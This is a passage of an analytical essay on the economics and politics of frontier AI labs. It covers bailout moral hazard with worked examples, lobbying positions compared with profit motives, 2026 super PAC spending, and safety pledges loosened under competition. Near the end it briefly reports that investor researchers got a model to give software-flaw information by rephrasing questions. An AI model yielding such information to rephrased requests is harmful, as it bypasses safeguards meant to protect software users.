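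David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that others would take the place of one that failed. That argument works well for the failure of a single lab but poorly for a bust in which several get into trouble together. Later that month Sacks pointed out how much of America's economic growth came from AI investment and said that the country could not afford to go backwards. A lender could easily read this as a hint that the promise of no bailout might not last, although the two statements do not contradict each other.

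The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter paid for by a political action committee, overstates the facts by saying that Friar "publicly urged" a backstop and leaving out the retraction. It is right that OpenAI asked the White House for tax credits. In October 2025 the company proposed extending a 35% credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would be worth $3.5 billion on a $10 billion project. A tax credit is a subsidy rather than a rescue, because the company gets it whether or not the project fails, but it still moves part of the cost to taxpayers.

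#### Public stakes in the labs

The debate in 2026 was mostly about whether the government should own part of the labs. In June Trump said that giving Americans a share in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan 2026) reported that the government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the AI companies, but that no legal mechanism existed for it. The talk of government ownership surprised some of the companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*.

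In July, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) described a possible gift of shares that would have been worth about $43 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Trump was still noncommittal in October, telling *Time* magazine "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A government that bought new shares in a lab during a crisis would be rescuing it, whereas a gift of shares to the government would not help the lab pay its bills. But the gift would make a later rescue more likely, because the government would lose money if the lab failed. Owning shares would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the lab's models less strictly.

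Opponents of a bailout want politicians to rule one out in advance. Sherer argues for this on behalf of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urges Democrats to refuse one. Such promises are hard to keep, because a government that has ruled out a bailout may still prefer one to a recession.

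#### Help through insurers and the military

Some public protection may already exist. Dayen (2026), in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, points out that private credit funds own many AI-related assets and that their parent companies often own life insurers, which hold some of the loans. If such an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders. Other insurers finance the guaranty funds and in many states can deduct the cost from their taxes. Dayen's concern is reasonable, but this protection is much narrower than a bailout. The guaranty funds cap payments, typically at around $250,000 for an annuity, and pay policyholders, not the labs or the insurer's shareholders. The main danger is that savers who feel safe do not check how an insurer invests, which makes risky AI loans easier to finance.

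Chatham House expects American labs to look for military work if consumer revenue disappoints. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, $200 million would cover less than two days of OpenAI's operating losses. Covering a full year would take about $44 billion, more than 4% of a $1 trillion defence budget. Defence contracts could keep a small lab in business, but their main value to the largest labs is that officials may hesitate to let an important military supplier fail.

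#### How an expected rescue rewards risk

Suppose a company wants to build a $10 billion data centre with $2 billion of shareholders' money and $8 billion of debt. The data centre has a 50% chance of being worth $16 billion and a 50% chance of being worth $2 billion. On average it is worth $9 billion, so nobody should build it.

Without a rescue, lenders get back only $2 billion if the project fails, so they need $14 billion if it succeeds to break even on average. That leaves the shareholders $2 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Their average return is $1 billion, less than the $2 billion they would put in, so they do not build.

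If lenders are certain that the government will repay them if the project fails, they ask for only $8 billion whether it succeeds or fails, ignoring ordinary interest. Shareholders then keep $8 billion if the project succeeds, which averages $4 billion across both outcomes, so they build. If the project fails, taxpayers pay the missing $6 billion. On average, shareholders gain $2 billion and taxpayers lose $3 billion.

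If lenders put the probability of a rescue at p, they need to be repaid $(14 − 6p) billion when the project succeeds, and the shareholders receive an average of $(1 + 3p) billion. This is more than the $2 billion they put in whenever p is above one third. A government can therefore encourage bad projects without promising a rescue, if lenders think there is a fair chance of one.

Lenders are most likely to expect a rescue for a company whose failure would damage the whole economy. A company they expect the government to save could borrow on better terms than a start-up with an identical project, even if the bust never came. A government that did intervene could reduce this advantage by keeping data centres and essential services running under new owners, while shareholders lost their investment and lenders took part of the loss.

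## Comparing what the companies lobby for with what they would gain

A company's motives are hard to judge from its lobbying alone. One method is to predict what the company would ask for if it cared only about profit, then compare that with what it has lobbied for. The prediction should come first, because people can find a selfish motive for almost any position once they know what it is.

### What profit alone would predict

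| Company | What its profits depend on | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models and new investment | One light national law, with no power to block releases |
| Anthropic | Closed models, sold mainly to businesses | The same, but with more support for tests it already runs |
| Google | Advertising, cloud and closed models | One light national law, enforced by existing regulators |
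| Meta | Advertising, with models it has often published | No licences and no duty to control a model after release |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud | Licences, if they favour approved data centres |
| xAI | Catching up with the leaders | Limits on the leaders and few duties for itself |
| Nvidia | Selling chips to all of them | Nothing that slows construction or excludes customers |

Critics who suspect regulatory capture would expect the leading companies to ask for strict rules, mainly to burden their rivals. A company that mainly wants to avoid costs would probably oppose a strict bill.

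### What the companies did

The next table draws on the companies' letters, testimony and public statements, and on press reports. A dash means the company's own position was unclear, sometimes because a trade association spoke for it.

| Company | Licensing, 2023 | SB 1047, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 | Federal preemption, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For | Against | Signed | Did not endorse | For |
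| Anthropic | Preferred tests and a register of large training runs | Leaned in favour after changes | Signed | For | Against, unless a strong federal law comes first |
| Google | Preferred existing regulators | Against | Signed | — | For |
| Meta | Chief AI scientist against | Against | Refused | — | For |
| Microsoft | For | — | Signed | — | For |
| xAI | Elon Musk wanted a regulator | Musk in favour | Signed the safety chapter only | — | — |
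| Nvidia | — | — | — | — | For |

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. Microsoft backed the idea later that month and added that the most capable models should run only in licensed data centres. Microsoft owns many data centres, so that rule would have suited it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of rival labs of trying to capture their regulators.

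OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the strict California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary and shows developers how to comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went beyond the Act. OpenAI suggested that California treat a company as compliant with SB 53 if it already followed the EU code or had a testing agreement with the federal government.

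In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had pressed for the freeze. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. In December 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that regulation by fifty different states would bring the industry to a halt.

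The largest companies therefore mostly opposed strict bills, which suggests that they wanted to avoid costs. Their opposition is limited evidence against the critics, because SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a leader that wanted to burden small rivals had little reason to support it. OpenAI and Microsoft did support licensing, which could have burdened small rivals more. Altman told the senators that the rules should not slow down small companies or open-source developers, but nobody had yet written a bill that would have tested that exemption.

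### The cases that fit badly

OpenAI supported a licensing agency in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 fifteen months later. It said that frontier AI should be left to the federal government, which is consistent with Altman's testimony asking for a federal agency. However, speaking in favour of licensing placed no obligations on OpenAI, whereas SB 1047 would have exposed it to lawsuits within a few years, so its actions are also consistent with favouring regulation in principle but not in practice.

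Anthropic's opposition to preemption is harder to explain by profit. A single national law would save it and its competitors money, but the saving is small. If twenty states each passed a slightly different law, and complying with each cost Anthropic $2 million a year, the total would be $40 million, or about 0.06% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. Anthropic also sells to businesses that care about safety, and may gain more than that from its reputation for safety.

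Musk's record is the oddest. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and in the same month set up xAI, which as a new lab would have gained from the pause. Self-interest explains Musk's support for SB 1047 less well, because the bill would have applied to xAI's next models as well as its rivals'. Musk's warnings about AI date from 2014, so they did not begin as a way to help xAI. But xAI later complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that Bullock called "barebones", so Musk's public support for safety rules is a poor guide to how the company acts under them.

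### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law in June 2026, eight days apart. The plans allow an unusually direct comparison because the companies run similar businesses and were answering the same question at nearly the same time.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The most capable models, with no figure given | Developers above set levels of compute and of revenue or spending |
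| Outside checks | Government evaluation before release, plus yearly audits | A qualified independent evaluator, working regularly |
| Power to stop a release | None | Several options, including a ban on new releases |
| State laws | Overridden where they cover the same frontier risks | Overridden only after a strong federal law, and narrowly |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would assign model evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the labs submit fifteen models in a year and CAISI can finish ten evaluations on time. The labs could legally release the other five without a completed evaluation.

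Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that OpenAI described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements and institutions its other proposals need. If Congress carried out the parts of the plan in the order they became feasible, the state laws might disappear years before the federal system worked. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until CAISI was ready.

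OpenAI's plan closely matches the prediction in the first table, except that the company accepts compulsory evaluations and audits. OpenAI also asks for enforceable penalties and says that companies should not get blanket protection from lawsuits. These would be real costs, although OpenAI already does much of the testing.

Anthropic's plan departs further from the prediction. Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic presents these as options and says policymakers could begin with a lighter version. Under the plan, the agency could act only on a list of specific violations, and might need a court's approval.

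The government used a similar power against Anthropic within two days of the plan's publication. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline and sent staff to Washington to argue against the order. Anthropic could oppose this order and still support its own proposal, because the order was an export control and did not rest on a published evaluation of the kind the company had proposed. Amodei also kept the government's power to block models in the plan of November 2026, after Anthropic had been subject to such an order.

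### Four checks on a company's motives

#### Does the position cost the company money?

The cost of a position depends on the chance that the company will ever have to pay it. A 45-day suspension of all Anthropic's models would cost up to $8.3 billion in revenue. If Anthropic thought that Congress had a 10% chance of passing its plan, and that the government would then have a 5% chance of imposing such a suspension, the expected cost would be

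0.10 × 0.05 × $8.3bn ≈ $42 million.

That is about five and a half hours of the company's revenue, so a proposal can sound very expensive and still cost the company little.

Losses that have already happened are more convincing evidence. Anthropic fell out with the US defence department over the military's use of Claude, and the department stopped working with it in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, reports that by June the department had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other models. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth up to $200 million, but the dispute alarmed potential investors a few months before its listing.

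#### Did the position change when the company's rank changed?

A company that supports strict rules only while it leads, or only while it trails, probably has a commercial reason. OpenAI was the clear leader when it asked for licensing. It was still at or near the front when it opposed SB 1047, so falling behind does not explain the change. By June 2026 it had become more willing to accept compulsory tests. It had fallen behind Anthropic by then, but several states had also passed laws and the public had become much more worried about AI, and any of these could have changed its position.

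Anthropic supported safety rules in 2023, when it was small and behind its rivals, and in 2026, when it was a leader. It has asked for more as it has grown, including a slowdown that would have protected its lead. Its rank therefore hasn't determined whether it supports safety rules, though it may have affected how much it asks for. Meta could provide a clearer test. If it came to rely on selling closed models and then dropped its objections to limits on open ones, commercial interest would be the obvious explanation.

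#### Does private lobbying match public statements?

In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. When the documents came out, Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wanted strict rules for future models and lighter ones for existing products, but on the tour Altman talked mostly about the strict rules.

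While Microsoft's lobbyists were pressing for a freeze on state AI laws in 2025, its chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, said publicly that it would hold back progress. A large company can employ people who disagree, and its lobbying is the better guide to what it wants from Congress.

In its plan, OpenAI calls New York's RAISE Act part of the foundation for a federal law. Yet its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who co-wrote the Act, out of Congress. The group supported the final, weaker version of the Act and objected to Bores largely because of the stricter original. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say it wasn't a company donation, but few legislators would ignore that it came from the company's president.

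Outsiders can rarely make a thorough comparison between what a company lobbies for and what it would gain. American companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. They can also let a trade association oppose a bill for them. Anthropic published its letters on SB 1047, so anyone can compare them with its public statements, but outsiders don't know what its lobbyists said in meetings.

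#### Did the company accept a version less harmful to rivals?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after legislators had limited the heavier duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It also put a similar threshold in its own plan. A company that wanted to burden start-ups would have objected to the exemption, or at least left it out of its own plan. Anthropic also suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, which could charge smaller developers less.

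OpenAI says that a law should not create "unnecessary barriers for startups" or lock in the industry's present structure, but its plan gives no threshold. Khan describes the audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it became able to compete at the frontier. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop buying products based on unevaluated frontier models. If CAISI had a long queue and tested the best-known labs first, a new developer could lose government customers while it waited. An amendment guaranteeing new developers a place in the queue would solve this, and OpenAI's response to it would be better evidence of its intentions than the plan is.

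### What studies of AI lobbying have found

The most detailed recent study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), relies on news reports. It lists 27 ways in which companies can influence or escape regulation and searches 100 articles for them. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters' coverage around three international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over the AI Act. The search covered parts of the period from October 2023 to March 2025.

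They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' conduct. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15.

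These arguments are for weaker rules, so the study suggests that AI companies more often try to loosen regulation than to tighten it. But its list of mechanisms has no entry for requests for strict rules meant to burden rivals. The researchers could have recorded such a request as lobbying, but they were not looking for it specifically, and it would seldom make the news.

The numbers also depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appears in 10 of the 25 articles from the forum but in only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which removes simple mistakes but doesn't show that another team would reach the same total. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs,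 so the 249 instances are best read as a catalogue of methods.

Interviews suggest something similar. For a study published in 2024, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems governments work on (agenda-setting), 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some aims at the expense of others. These are the informed opinions of a small group, and the number who mention a method does not show how well it works. Birhane and colleagues also cite work by Gorwa and others based on freedom of information requests, which is more useful for checking private lobbying than interviews or news reports because such requests can reveal what companies wrote to officials in private.

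### Campaign money in 2026

AI companies, their executives and their investors spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on a campaign if they do not coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Crypto groups spent $170 million, more than twice as much, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

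Most of the AI money came from two networks that wanted opposite things.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each), Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei ($1m) |
| Spending by late June, with allied groups | $22m | Nearly $28m |
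| New York's 12th District | Over $8.1m against Alex Bores | About $15m for Bores |
| Likely range for the whole campaign | $32–51m | $28–47m |

The spending figures to late June come from Fortune (2026), and most of the rest come from Stan. The last row is an inference. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, which brings the industry-backed side to at least $32 million and leaves at most $47 million of the $79 million for the safety-backed side. The safety-backed side had already spent nearly $28 million by June, so the industry-backed side can have spent at most about $51 million. The two sides were therefore much more evenly matched than the usual picture of an industry united against regulation suggests.

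Spending on Congress is only part of the total. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and had just over $20 million left after the election. Even if spending on Congress was at the top of the range above, about $70 million must have gone elsewhere or been promised but not yet paid. Some of the money went into state politics, including to a group that supported a candidate for governor of Florida. Meta also has its own super PACs, which Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists separately from both networks.

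In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, which opposes efforts to "freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU, 2026). That matches Anthropic's public position on preemption. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the money on elections. This condition has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. The gift was also small for Anthropic, which earned $20 million about every three hours in the third quarter.

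Neither network got much for its money. Leading the Future defeated Bores in the New York primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was another supporter of regulation who had campaigned on AI safety. The network then mostly avoided close races. Just before the election, Sledge reported that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested seats in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican senator's campaign in South Carolina, which also failed. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

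A super PAC can still influence legislators who fear it will spend against them next time. White thinks the crypto groups' influence rests largely on this fear, and that their defeats have weakened it. The same is probably true of the AI groups, since members of Congress can now point to opponents of the industry who won.

### The critics' reading and the companies' reply

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts the OpenAI and Anthropic sides together. It puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million and argues that such sums drown out everyone else. On this view, the argument between the two sides is part of the problem, because voters hear a lot about the catastrophic risks and state laws that interest the labs, and less about jobs, privacy or the data centres that 70% of Americans do not want near their homes.

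Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, which defines safety as the prevention of extreme dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. Khan calls this definition defensible, because a catastrophe would come from those dangers, but also convenient, because it leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which most AI regulation deals with and which cost companies money every day. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legislators who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for advice. If the legislators are also in a hurry, their rules are likely to reflect that advice.

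The labs reply that they know most about their models and would deserve more criticism if they kept quiet about the dangers. Both say that governments should make the decisions. Their plans also leave more to states and courts than the critics suggest. OpenAI would let states continue to regulate matters such as child protection and electricity. Anthropic goes further and says that a federal law should not displace state rules or lawsuits outside the few functions that Congress expressly takes over. Preemption also has supporters outside the AI companies. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the two members of Congress who drafted the act, one from each party, also argued for greater uniformity.

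The critics are right that the companies influence the policy agenda. Interviewed experts mentioned this more than any other form of influence, and a company that tells the truth about one danger can still draw attention away from another. But adding all the money together hides a disagreement between the companies over state laws. In New York, a network that OpenAI's president helps fund and one that Anthropic backs spent on opposite sides of the same election. The best remedy for the imbalance is probably to give governments their own experts. Both labs recommend this, and it would make legislators less dependent on them.

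### Whether financial pressure has changed policies or releases

Large fixed commitments to buy compute make it more expensive for a lab to delay a model. Suppose a new model would bring Anthropic another $1 billion in revenue a month. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If it bought compute only as needed, a month's delay would cost it $1 billion in sales but save $580 million at that rate, for a net cost of $420 million. If it had already committed to pay for the compute, the delay would cost the full $1 billion, more than twice as much. The cost is lower if the lab can use the idle chips for research or safety tests.

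A stock market listing adds a different kind of pressure, because executives have to report results every quarter and explain disappointing ones, and employees can watch the value of their shares. It also gives the public some protection, because a listed company has to publish its main risks and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors about them.

Labs had loosened some of their safety promises before competitive and financial pressures reached their present levels. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models if it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance, and argued that stopping would achieve little while its rivals continued. Both companies gave competition as the reason. Money may have mattered too, since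 a lab that falls behind finds it harder to attract investors, but we can't tell from these changes how much was due to fear of losing the race and how much to the need to pay bills.

Anthropic's behaviour around its listing does not fit the simple prediction that investors make a lab less careful. It published its plan for government control over releases while preparing to sell shares. Within weeks of the sale, it delayed its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models. However, one company's conduct over a few months is little evidence, and Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion. The pressure to be less careful would be much greater if its revenue stopped growing in 2028, when its scheduled compute payments will be far higher.

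A company that invests in a lab may not want the lab's products released quickly. According to media reports that Roytburg cites, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found that they could get information about software flaws out of Fable by rephrasing a question. They took the finding to the White House, and the Commerce Department's order followed. Amazon may simply have been worried, but it also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that it would often see Anthropic as an enemy. The analyst also expected the order to make OpenAI more hesitant about its next release, because a similar ban could cost it billions of dollars.

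Comparing labs over time would give better evidence. Suppose the average time between the end of a model's training and its release fell from 60 days to 40 at Anthropic after it went public, and from 60 to 50 at OpenAI, which was still private. The 10-day drop at both labs would probably reflect competition or faster testing, and going public could explain at most the other 10 days of Anthropic's drop. Each lab releases only a few major models a year, so the comparison would take several years to become reliable, and the labs would have to publish when training ended.

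Documents could settle the matter sooner. An email telling a safety team to finish before the end of a quarter would be strong evidence, and so would an outside evaluator's report that a lab had cut testing time after signing a large compute contract. If a lab short of cash held back a finished model because it failed a test, while a rival was selling a similar one, that would be evidence for the other side.
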